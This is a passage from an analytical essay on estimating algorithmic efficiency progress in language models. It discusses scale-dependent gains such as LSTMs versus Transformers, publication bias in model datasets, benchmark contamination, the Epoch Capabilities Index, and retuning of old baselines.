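If a later model uses R times less compute and comes out t months after the first, the annual factor is R^(12/t). For GPT-5 and Grok 4, R is about 5 and t is about 1, which gives the 5^12 mentioned earlier. Both compute figures are estimates, so the true R could easily be 2.5. The table shows how much that would change the annual factor if the same two models had come out further apart.

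| Gap between releases | Annual factor if the saving is 5x | Annual factor if the saving is 2.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 240 million | 60,000 |
| 3 months | 625x | 39x |
| 6 months | 25x | 6.3x |
| 12 months | 5x | 2.5x |
| 24 months | 2.2x | 1.6x |

A twofold error in compute changes the estimated annual rate by a factor of about 4,000 when the gap is one month, but by a factor of only 1.4 when it is two years. The 5x also probably reflects a difference between the methods two companies were using at about the same time, with little or no improvement in between. Scher had the same problem. When the data included Grok 4, whose compute is less certain, the rates for levels 50 to 65 ranged from 145 million to 2.7 × 10^16 per year.

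Genuine improvements can mislead in the same way. Hernandez and Brown report that OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 with 5x less compute after two months. That would be an annual rate of about 16,000x. They warn that such figures, from one team over a short period, aren't comparable with the trend in image classification.

### Rules for reporting a rate

A fixed-level estimate should therefore come with the rates at all the levels tested, because an average can depend heavily on one of them. If one summary figure is needed, the median is safer than the mean. With each rate, the researcher should report the number of models on the line (not just the number that reached the level), the dates of the first and last models, and the range of rates found by removing each model in turn. The test also has to stay the same. Scher expects Artificial Analysis to change the benchmarks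 in its index over time, and a score of 65 on a revised index would no longer represent the same capability level.

There should also be a minimum time span, and two years seems reasonable, since a twofold error in compute then has little effect on the rate. If we also require at least five models on the line, only levels 5, 15 and 20 of Scher's table remain, with rates of 16x, 11x and 8.6x. These three aren't independent, as all of them start with GPT-4, and the rates for the two easier levels are probably too high because GPT-4 was so far above them. Level 20 is the best supported, with eight models over 28 months. It also comes close to the separate figure the critic asked for, because it measures how fast others caught up with a GPT model. Even so, removing a single model can move its rate to anywhere between 7.8x and 33x.

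But a two-year minimum rules out any estimate for the capability levels that models have reached most recently, which are usually the ones forecasters and governments care about most.

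## Efficiency gains that depend on how much compute is used

Some methods save a larger share of the compute in big training runs than in small ones. If developers adopt such a method and then keep increasing their training compute, its advantage over the old method keeps growing, even without further inventions. A researcher who has only a list of models, dates and compute figures could easily mistake this growth for a series of new inventions.

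### How one invention can look like yearly progress

The reducible loss is the part of the loss above the floor E. If developers divide compute sensibly between parameters and data, the reducible loss falls roughly as a power of training compute C. Suppose it is a × C^(−p) for an older method and b × C^(−q) for a newer one. To match an older model with budget C, the newer method needs a budget C′ such that

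b × C′^(−q) = a × C^(−p)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, C cancels out and the gain is the same at every budget. If q is larger than p, the gain grows with the budget. If q is smaller, the gain shrinks as the budget grows, and above some budget the newer method is worse than the older one.

Small differences between the exponents have a large effect on how much compute is needed. Halving the reducible loss takes about 10,000 times as much compute with an exponent of 0.075, and about 1,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.1. So with each halving, the compute the first method needs relative to the second grows about tenfold.

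The formula expresses the gain in terms of the older method's budget. In terms of the newer method's budget, C′, the same gain is (a/b)^(1/p) × C′^(q/p − 1). With the exponents above, the gain grows as the cube root of C′.

Suppose everyone switches to the newer method in year 0, when a typical compute budget is 10^18 FLOP and the gain is 10x. Nobody invents anything afterwards, but budgets grow 4x a year.

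| Year | Training budget (FLOP) | Compute the older method would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 | 10^19 | 10x |
| 1 | 4 × 10^18 | 6.3 × 10^19 | 16x |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^19 | 2.6 × 10^21 | 40x |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 160x |

The efficiency gain grows about 1.6x per year, and effective compute, measured against the older method, grows 6.3x per year. But the compute needed for any fixed capability doesn't fall after year 0. Reproducing the year-0 model in year 6 still takes 10^18 FLOP.

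Byrnes relies on this mechanism in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* when he attributes much of the 8-month doubling time to growing compute budgets. Because budgets have grown over time, the extra gain from larger budgets looks like progress over time when an equation gives old and new methods the same exponent. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho concedes that statistical models tend to assume this problem doesn't exist, and that fixed-level comparisons don't have enough good data to detect it.

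### LSTMs against Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues looked for differences in exponents in their controlled experiments. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million on a sample of C4, a public collection of web text. Each model saw 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before its best point. For each type of network, they took the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest.

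The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It needed 7.9x less compute to reach the easier of two loss levels and 29x less to reach the harder one.

Most of the other changes they tested had little effect on the exponent. They built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four later refinements, including newer ways of encoding word positions and normalising signals between layers. Its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as the modern version's. Changing the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, also made little difference.

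### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The second large scale-dependent gain in their account comes from correcting the standard advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, where C is training compute. In 2022, the DeepMind researchers who trained the Chinchilla model found that parameters and data should grow about equally.

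Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it. They took the 2022 scaling law as true and worked out the loss of a model sized by the 2020 advice. They then asked how much compute the 2022 advice would need for the same loss. Their formula gives these values:

| Compute under the 2020 advice (FLOP) | Gain from switching to the 2022 advice |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6x |
| 10^18 | 1.1x |
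| 10^19 | 1.0x |
| 10^20 | 1.2x |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7x |
| 10^24 | 18x |

The gain almost disappears around 10^19 FLOP, because the two recommendations happen to coincide there, and then grows with more compute. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 partly because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and finding it took many expensive runs.

This example also shows why a gain "at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP" is ambiguous. The gain is 3.7x if that is the budget of a developer following the old advice, but the same formula gives about 7x if the developer is following the new advice. For the comparison with LSTMs, the fitted coefficients give totals close to the published ones only if C is the Transformer's budget.

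### Adding up the gains from 2012 to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues estimated progress at the frontier by extending their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading training budget in 2023. The November 2026 version of their paper gives a much lower total than the previous version.

| Change | Earlier version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by the 2020 advice | 725x | 352x |
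| 2020 advice to 2022 advice | 3.7x | 3.7x |
| Everything else they count | 2.6x | about 2.6x |
| Total | 6,930x | 3,360x |

The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for ICML 2026 still gives 6,930x. The whole revision comes from the first row. In the earlier version, the measured gap between LSTM and Transformer was 6.28x at the easier loss level and 26x at the harder one, so it grew by a factor of 4.1. The revised gaps are 7.9x and 29x, which is growth by a factor of 3.7. Both measured gaps went up, but the slower growth between them probably explains much of the fall in the extrapolated figure.

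At small compute budgets, the total gain is under 100x, which multiplies less than 10x from the changes they tested by less than 10x from those they took from other studies. So most of the 3,360x gain depends on budgets having grown. The two scale-dependent changes make up about 88% of the 3,360x on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the total for the same period at 22,000x, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. The larger gap makes the reconstruction more believable. Byrnes had been puzzled that the earlier version explained nearly all of the 22,000x while leaving out several innovations, especially the techniques that let models handle long texts. With the revised total, those innovations and better data could explain more of the gain. The 22,000x estimate may also be too high.

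### The same models can show fast progress or none

Gundlach and colleagues also imagine a series of Transformers whose compute budgets rise at the historical rate of 4.2x per year. These models use "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by 63% per year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary ("dense") Transformers.

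The 63% comes almost entirely from the difference in exponents. It means the gain over LSTMs grows with about the 0.34 power of the Transformer's compute, since 4.2^0.34 is 1.63. To keep up, someone still using LSTMs would have to multiply their compute by about 6.8 each year, while someone using dense Transformers would always need only twice as much compute as the mixture-of-experts developer.

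Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% rate is useful for describing how far the field has moved from its 2012 methods. It is little help in forecasting how much less compute it will take to train today's best model next year, because that model would not be trained as an LSTM.

The zero is probably too low, because the gain from mixture of experts also seems to grow with scale. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at the Chinese company Ant Group. They found that the advantage over dense models grew with compute and with the number of experts left idle for each token. Their formula predicted a gain of more than 7x at 10^22 FLOP. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It matched a 6.1-billion-parameter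 dense model trained on the same trillion tokens, using less than a seventh of the compute.

The same formula implies that, when a model uses about 3% of its experts at a time, the gain rises by roughly a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute. With budgets growing 4.2x per year, the gain over dense Transformers would grow by about 15% per year. Using 7x instead of 2x in the reconstruction would raise the total from 3,360x to about 12,000x. But the design tested by Tian and colleagues dates from 2025, so it can't simply count towards progress up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the gains from newer ways of scaling the number of experts may depend on scale, but leave these methods out because they fall outside the period.

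Measuring progress at a fixed compute budget avoids some of this confusion. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from 2026, compares two figures from the earlier version of the paper. The total gain is 21,400x, or about 3.5x per year, when budgets rise as they did from 2017 to 2025, but only 155x, or about 1.9x per year, when budgets stay at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the gain at the fixed budget comes from the single switch to Transformers, so the rate would be much lower over a period that starts after the switch.

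Forethought concludes that a legal cap on the size of training runs would stay effective longer than people have assumed, because models below the cap would improve more slowly than 3x per year. That seems right for predicting text, but it's less clear for scores on useful tasks, because developers under a cap could still benefit from better data and distilling existing models.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

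Ho raises several objections in his Epoch AI essay on the earlier figures, mainly that the conclusion extrapolates too far from the experiments. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so reaching 2023 budgets meant extending the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The efficiency gap might grow quickly in tiny models and level off in larger ones.

The total depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. In the paper's own sensitivity check, changing that difference by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360x to as little as 485x or as much as 35,860x. A second version of the check gives a range of 17x to 2.16 million x. Judging by the arithmetic, the first version keeps the gap fixed near 10^14 FLOP and varies the slopes of the lines from there, while the second keeps the fitted coefficients fixed, which also changes the gap in the range where the experiments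 measured it. If so, the first range is more sensible. Over eleven years, it corresponds to annual factors of 1.8x to 2.6x, so the yearly rate varies much less than the total.

Other studies offer some support for the size of the gap at intermediate budgets. The earlier version put the Transformer's advantage at about 91x for budgets typical of 2017. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60x from published models, and Sanderson and colleagues (2025) estimated 20x to 50x at around 10^19 FLOP. All three estimates are far larger than the gap in the smallest experiments, although the extrapolated figure of 91x is the highest.

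The LSTM exponent is probably the weakest part of the estimate. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The result also applies only to a plain one-layer LSTM that someone could have built in 2012. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern relative of the LSTM reaches a lower training loss than Transformers for the same compute. The 352x figure is therefore a comparison with a 2012-style LSTM, and it doesn't show that LSTM-like networks in general scale badly.

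Ho also objects that the study covers data only through estimates from other papers and leaves out post-training. Both could change how the estimated gains vary with compute, but it's hard to say in which direction. Forethought cites research that found filtering the training text helps when training uses little compute but hurts when it uses a lot, so its gain would shrink with scale. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems probably helps more at larger scale, because it rewards successful attempts and a very weak model almost never succeeds. But nobody has measured its gain as a function of compute.

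Ho thinks the recent progress that came without much growth in training compute is more likely due to better data than to scale-dependent gains. Even at frontier compute budgets, the reconstruction gives a rate well below his guess of 10x per year, though he doubts the two figures are directly comparable.

Another check uses a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach compared the record holders with the smallest version of GPT-2 and found that the compute needed fell by about 1.6x per year from 2019 to 2026. His team's paper implies almost the same rate at 10^18 FLOP, where a 155x gain from 2012 to 2023 comes to 1.58x per year.

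The match is weaker than it looks, because the paper's average includes the switch to Transformers, which happened before 2019. From 2019 to 2023, the years both sources cover, the paper predicts a total gain of 2.9x, while the competition's rate implies 6.8x. Gundlach suspects that some of the record holders' tricks work only on this task or at this model size, but also thinks the paper probably missed some innovations. The competition's gains look about the same for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. So at least some steady progress doesn't seem to depend on growing compute budgets, and the paper may have undercounted it.

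### What a larger experiment would have to show

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) shows what a more convincing test could look like. It compares a standard Transformer with several modified designs, using budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. The best design adds layers partway through training. Its advantage over the standard Transformer grew from 1.30x at the smallest budget to 1.55x at the largest.

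They tuned each design separately. This was essential, because one of the new designs lost its better exponent when they gave it the settings that suited the standard Transformer. They then used the fitted line to predict the loss of a run with 8x more compute than any in the fit. The model from that run, with 7.4 billion parameters, did slightly better than predicted.

That is a much shorter extrapolation than the one from LSTMs to 2023 budgets, but Chen and colleagues made the large run only for the new design. Their estimate of a 1.8x advantage at that budget therefore relies on an extrapolated line for the standard Transformer. The new design's advantage grows by about 9% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs more than doubles.

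A larger comparison of LSTMs and Transformers would need to tune both separately at several sizes and include held-out runs for each. It should also use longer sequences. Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which may understate the gap, because Kaplan and colleagues had traced much of the Transformer's advantage to its use of long contexts.

The experiment could then test whether the gap keeps growing at the same rate. If it does, a gap of 29x for a Transformer trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP should grow to roughly 100x at 10^18 FLOP. Checking this would take an LSTM run of about 10^20 FLOP, as large as the biggest runs Chen and colleagues used for their fits. If the gap were still around 30x, most of the 3,360x would be an artefact of the extrapolation.

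Experiments at much larger scales would be very expensive, because the LSTM's compute needs rise faster than the Transformer's. At a Transformer budget of 10^20 FLOP, the predicted gap is about 450x, so the matching LSTM would need around 5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is several times the leading budget that Gundlach and colleagues assume for 2023. Even a well-funded experiment would therefore leave two or more orders of magnitude to extrapolation.

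To answer Ho's other objection, researchers would have to train both kinds of network on old and new text collections at each compute budget, and see whether the gain from better data grows or shrinks. Post-training would be harder to include because it follows several other training stages, each with its own choices, and because researchers have no agreed way to measure the broad abilities it is meant to improve.

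## Collecting past models: what was published and which benchmarks lasted

A researcher fitting one equation to many models first has to find them, mostly in papers written for other purposes. Each step of the search leaves some models out. This does little harm if the omissions are random, but it can badly distort the estimated rate of progress if a model's score affects whether it is included.

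### How Ho and colleagues built their dataset

For their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues searched for papers that reported perplexity on Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 or WikiText-103. These are standard collections of text, and the two WikiText benchmarks share a test set. The team found about 410 models in 226 papers and also tested 25 models themselves, then narrowed the data down.

| Step | Rule | What drops out |
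|---|---|---|
| Search | The paper reports perplexity on one of the three benchmarks | Unpublished models, and models tested only in other ways |
| Choice within a paper | Models must differ clearly in size, algorithm or dataset; if a paper lists ten or more, those with the lowest perplexity get priority | Weaker variants and minor changes |
| Information | Perplexity, date, number of parameters and amount of training data are known | Models whose developers gave few details |
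| Exclusions | No distillation, pruning or compression, automated design search, or looking up stored text | Several ways of getting more from a given budget |
| Cap | At most three models per paper | Extra sizes from large model families |

About 231 models remained of the 370 that had enough information according to one appendix. The cap removed about 50 models according to the main text but about 35 according to another appendix, so most of the drop must have another cause, presumably the exclusions.

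Preferring each paper's best results can overstate progress, even when the rule is the same for old and new papers. The best of fourteen variants will usually beat the best of two, even if the methods are equally good. If later papers tried more variants, some of the measured progress comes from having more results to choose from.

The cap is there because models from one paper share code, data and many design choices. The paper on Meta's OPT models had supplied 14 entries, which provide much less information than 14 independent observations. As a check, Ho and colleagues kept all the models and estimated how strongly the errors within a paper were correlated (about 0.45). The doubling time changed only from 8.4 to 8.1 months. They call the two results consistent, which is fair for the central value, but the short end of the interval fell from 4.5 months to 2.9, which raises the upper limit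 on progress from 6.3x per year to about 18x.

There are also few models from before 2017. Ho and colleagues compared rates of progress before and after various cutoff years and found a pronounced difference only for 2017, which a handful of early papers could explain. When they used only the 127 models that weren't Transformers, the central estimate of the doubling time was 8.8 months, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that efficiency fell, so this half of the dataset isn't enough on its own to show that there was any progress.

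### What happens when only good results are published

Researchers rarely publish a language model that does worse than those already published. A team with a large budget can meet that standard with an ordinary method, but a team with a small budget needs an unusually good one. Published models trained with less compute will therefore tend to use better methods, even if compute and method quality are unrelated among all the models people trained. Survivorship has a similar effect over longer periods, because researchers stop building on methods that disappoint, and published models increasingly derive from the successful ones.

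In a toy dataset of twelve models, the score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute and by 5 points per year, and a strong method adds 12 points over a weak one.

| Training budget (FLOP) | Year 1, weak method | Year 1, strong method | Year 2, weak method | Year 2, strong method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 34 | 46 | 39 | 51 |
| 10^21 | 44 | 56 | 49 | 61 |
| 10^22 | 54 | 66 | 59 | 71 |

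The true annual factor is 10^(5/10), or 3.2x, and a regression of score on year and the logarithm of compute recovers it exactly. Suppose a model needs 40 points to get published in year 1 and 50 in year 2. The models with 34, 39 and 49 points then go unpublished. The same regression on the other nine gives 7.08 points per tenfold increase in compute and 6.95 points per year, so the estimated annual factor rises to 10^(6.95/7.08), or 9.6x.

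Two things went wrong. All the surviving models with the smallest budget have strong methods, so extra compute seems to help less than it does. And because the bar rose faster than methods improved, the survivors from year 2 are a more select group, which makes the yearly improvement look larger. Other bars give different results:

| Bar in year 1 | Bar in year 2 | Models left | Points per tenfold compute | Points per year | Annual factor |
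|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12 | 10 | 5 | 3.2x |
| 38 | 38 | 11 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 2.5x |
| 40 | 45 | 10 | 7.4 | 5 | 4.7x |
| 40 | 50 | 9 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 9.6x |

This kind of selection doesn't always inflate the estimated rate. If the bar stays at 38, a weak model that would have gone unpublished in year 1 is published a year later, and progress looks too slow. I expect real bars to rise faster than methods improve, because growing budgets also push them up. The toy example exaggerates the size of the effect, because a strong method is worth about 16x the compute of a weak one and no model below the bar is published. The same correlation between compute and quality can arise without a publication bar if better laboratories choose different budgets.

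Fixed-level comparisons have a different problem because they need new models that match an old score with little compute. A model that only matches a five-year-old score is hard to publish unless the paper is about its low compute use. When such models are missing, catch-up progress looks slower than it was. Ho and colleagues estimate a 22,000x reduction in compute over the whole period, but note that they never directly observe a reduction that large, or even one of 10,000x. They add that early researchers probably didn't train with enough compute for anyone to observe such a reduction.

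### Changes in how researchers measured perplexity

A model predicts the next word better when it can see more of the preceding text (its context), and contexts grew longer over the years. Ho and colleagues roughly calculate that this may have reduced loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. If their estimate of 2.7x per year includes all of that effect, removing it would leave between about 1.5x and 2.4x. This range assumes that equal cuts in loss are worth equal multiples of compute, which is only approximately true. Removing the whole effect would also go too far, because handling long contexts is partly an algorithmic achievement.

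Other changes came as single jumps. Ho and colleagues cite a case where splitting text into pieces of words instead of whole words lowered an LSTM's perplexity by about 30%, with nothing else changed. In another case, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a GPT-3 copy lowered its perplexity on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so each change looks like more than three years of progress.

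They argue that evaluation practice can't have shifted by close to 10% in an average year. That seems right for the whole period, because a single 30% drop spread over eleven years would account for less than a third of the trend. But a rate fitted only to the few years around such a drop could be far off. When they included vocabulary size in the equation, the doubling time was 8.0 months, close to the main result.

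### The few benchmarks that last

Perplexity tests stay useful for a long time because models can nearly always predict a little better. Tests with right and wrong answers eventually saturate, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and their scores no longer show which is better. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

A long series of scores has to rely on the few tests that stayed in use, which aren't typical. A test that models solve within months leaves almost no history, so the tests that lasted may over-represent skills that improved slowly. But the longer a test is used, the more chance developers have to train for it, which makes progress look faster. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

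*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) provides some evidence on the second effect. It compared how GPT-3 and other models of that generation performed on datasets released before and after the models' training data was collected. The models did better on the older datasets, even allowing for difficulty. On classification tasks that can't have been in the training data, they rarely had a statistically significant advantage over always giving the most common answer.

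Developers can also prepare a model for a kind of question without showing it the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it malpractice. To adjust for it, they gave every model the same additional training on task-relevant data before testing it. A chart on the paper's page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems shows the result for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Newer models score higher than older ones with the same pre-training compute before the adjustment, but old and new models follow the same scaling law after it.

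If we take this result at face value, the newer models were more compute-efficient on MMLU only because they had been prepared for that kind of test. This weakens Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which relies on MMLU scores. There may still have been algorithmic progress, because the extra training could also have given older models some real improvements that the newer ones already had. Whether test preparation should count as progress again depends on the question being asked. It reduces the compute needed to reach a given MMLU score, but it may do little for other abilities.

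Dropping suspect benchmarks can change an estimated rate of progress even if the models stay in almost the same order, so checking the order isn't enough. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined benchmark scores into a quality measure and used it to estimate how fast the price of AI fell at constant quality. Excluding benchmarks flagged for contamination left the model rankings almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998. Yet it moved the price trend by 0.49 log points per year, a factor of about 1.6, when the trend itself was only 0.73. The trend moved because it depends on the distances between models, and those did change. Estimates of algorithmic progress that use benchmark scores can have the same problem.

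### Combining benchmarks into one scale

Joining many short-lived tests into one long scale is a partial remedy. Ho and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper, and Epoch AI maintains an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both use an equation from educational testing, where students often take different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply the score changes around D. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

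The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. An early model and a recent one may share no benchmarks, but models from the years between were tested on both old and new ones, and their scores show how much harder the new ones are. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. By late 2026 the ECI covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It leaves out models from before 2023 because the data are too sparse, so it can't fill the gaps in the early record.

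*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, November 2026) changed how Epoch AI fits the equation. The new version estimates a range of plausible capabilities for each model and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval is relative to them.

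Scores near 100% are still hard to convert into capability estimates. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the ECI to calculate how precisely one score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, measures a model's capability. A score of 50% determines it to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within 4. A perfect score corresponds to infinite capability in the equation, so Epoch AI treats 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected to how much the estimates depend on this choice. With ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% would put it 44 points above. That 11-point difference is over half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, though a model's other scores normally reduce the effect on its estimate.

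The intervals can't correct for test preparation, because a model trained for many of the tests can score the same as a more capable one. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index inherits this weakness, and mentions some evidence that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are tuned to benchmarks more aggressively. This tuning matters more for estimating algorithmic progress than for ranking models, because the models with known training compute are mostly open-weight. If the tuning has increased over time, it would inflate the estimated rate of progress.

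Epoch AI runs some tests itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards, which limits developers' ability to report only flattering results. It also uses some scores reported by developers, mostly for older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so the early part of the scale probably depends on them most. Epoch AI keeps each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, which gives newer models more chances at a high score because they tend to have more such settings. Some tests also contain mistakes. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers, and Epoch AI rescales the scores to allow for this.

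The equation also assumes that one number can describe a model. In the 2025 paper, Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, the photograph-location test, while some Gemini models did the reverse. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four, including one for scientific knowledge and reasoning and one for agentic work. If developers shift their effort between these areas while the mix of benchmarks also changes, progress measured on a single scale can speed up or slow down for reasons that have little to do with efficiency.

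### Checks on a collection of models

Researchers should set the inclusion rules before fitting a rate. Under Ho and colleagues' criterion of a "significant difference in the algorithms", two careful people could choose different models from the same paper. A list of the excluded models, with reasons, lets others add them back and refit the rate. Zhu preregistered the benchmark audit, which removes the temptation to drop tests that spoil the result.

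Reweighting can help when some kinds of model are under-represented. If code repositories and theses suggest that only half of the weak, low-budget models were published, each published one can count twice. But reweighting can't restore a group that is missing altogether, like the weak models trained with 10^20 FLOP in the toy example. In that case, it works better to use only the models trained with 10^22 FLOP, which all scored high enough to be published. Their scores rise by 5 points a year. If controlled experiments showed that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the estimate would be the correct 3.2x a year.

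It also makes sense to refit the equation leaving out one paper at a time, then one laboratory at a time. Removing single models is too weak a test, because the remaining models from the same paper share its peculiarities. Researchers can leave out benchmarks in the same way, checking whether the estimated rate of progress changes rather than whether the ranking does. They can also score each model separately on tests that existed when it was trained and on tests that came out later. If the rate is much higher on the older tests, test preparation is a likely reason, though the newer tests may also measure different skills.

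## Comparing old and new methods when the old ones were poorly tuned

Before a training run, the developer has to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step, and the batch size is the number of examples the program averages over before taking a step. Other settings control regularisation, which keeps a network from memorising its training data. Bad choices can waste most of the compute, but searching for good ones also uses a lot of compute, because testing each combination takes a training run. Five values for each of six settings make 5^6, or 15,625, combinations.

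Researchers tend to tune their own new methods carefully, then compare them with older methods that use settings copied from earlier papers. The measured improvement therefore includes the effect of better tuning as well as that of the new method.

For example, an old method might need 100 units of compute at its published settings but only 40 after careful tuning, while a new method needs 10. The new method's gain is 10x over the published version and 4x over the tuned one. Spread over five years, those gains are about 1.6x and 1.3x per year.

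What an old method could have achieved is hard to define, because it depends on what people knew at the time. Hernandez and Brown first wanted to know what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a lot of compute, but nobody can observe that. The closest substitute they thought of was to give the problems to clever physicists and mathematicians who don't know modern machine learning and have no access to modern results, but this would be very expensive. In practice, researchers retune old methods with hindsight, often using techniques that didn't exist when the methods were developed.

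### Retuning the LSTM

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared LSTMs with two newer designs that had beaten them in published results. These were the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, a design found by an automated search over thousands of candidates. They gave each design the same number of parameters and used an automatic tuner to choose the learning rate, the regularisation and a few other settings. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trial runs. The table shows perplexity on Penn Treebank (lower is better) for networks of 24 to 28 million parameters.

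| Network | Earlier published result | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (2014), 69.0 (2016) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 (2016) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (2016) | 59.7 |

In the published results, the two newer designs beat the best LSTM of similar size by 4 or 5 points. After tuning, the LSTM beat both by more than 1.0 point, the margin Melis and colleagues considered reliable. They suspect that the Recurrent Highway Network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a new model.

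The first 9 points of improvement, from the 2014 LSTM to the 2016 one, came partly from two new techniques. The next 11 came mostly from tuning, although the tuner could also make small changes to the design. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. At that rate, the 11 points equal roughly a year and a half of progress.

Settings also transfer badly between datasets. On WikiText-2, a one-layer LSTM had a perplexity (lower is better) of 76.3 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for WikiText-2. Earlier papers had generally reused the Penn Treebank settings.

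*An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) also reports that a well-tuned LSTM can beat more complex designs, but notes that this success had been limited to modest datasets. None of these comparisons included a Transformer, so they don't show that the later switch from LSTMs to Transformers was a mistake.

### Old image models with new training recipes

ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, scored 75.3% on ImageNet with its original training procedure. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, left the network unchanged and raised this to 80.4% with a better procedure. But that run made 600 passes over the images instead of 90, so it used nearly seven times the compute. Their shortest procedure made 100 passes over smaller images. It used a little under 60% of the original compute and still reached 78.1%.

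*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) did the same for the larger ResNet-200. Better training raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes to the network added another 1.2 points. So training accounted for about three quarters of the improvement, though the new procedure was again much longer (350 passes).

Training two networks with the same recipe doesn't make a comparison fair. Wightman and colleagues developed one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, an image Transformer with about as many parameters, and tested each recipe on both networks.

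| Recipe designed for | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| DeiT-S | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Each network wins with its own recipe. If both use their own, DeiT-S leads by half a point.

These modern recipes include techniques such as blending two training images into one, which date from 2017 or later. A team in 2015 couldn't have found them by trying more learning rates. The same problem is more obvious in an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2022), in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that reads handwritten digits. The original data had been lost, so he put together a close substitute, on which the rebuilt network made 82 errors in 2,007 test images. He kept the amount of data and the network's basic layout but changed how it learned:

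| Change, added to those above it | Errors |
|---|---|
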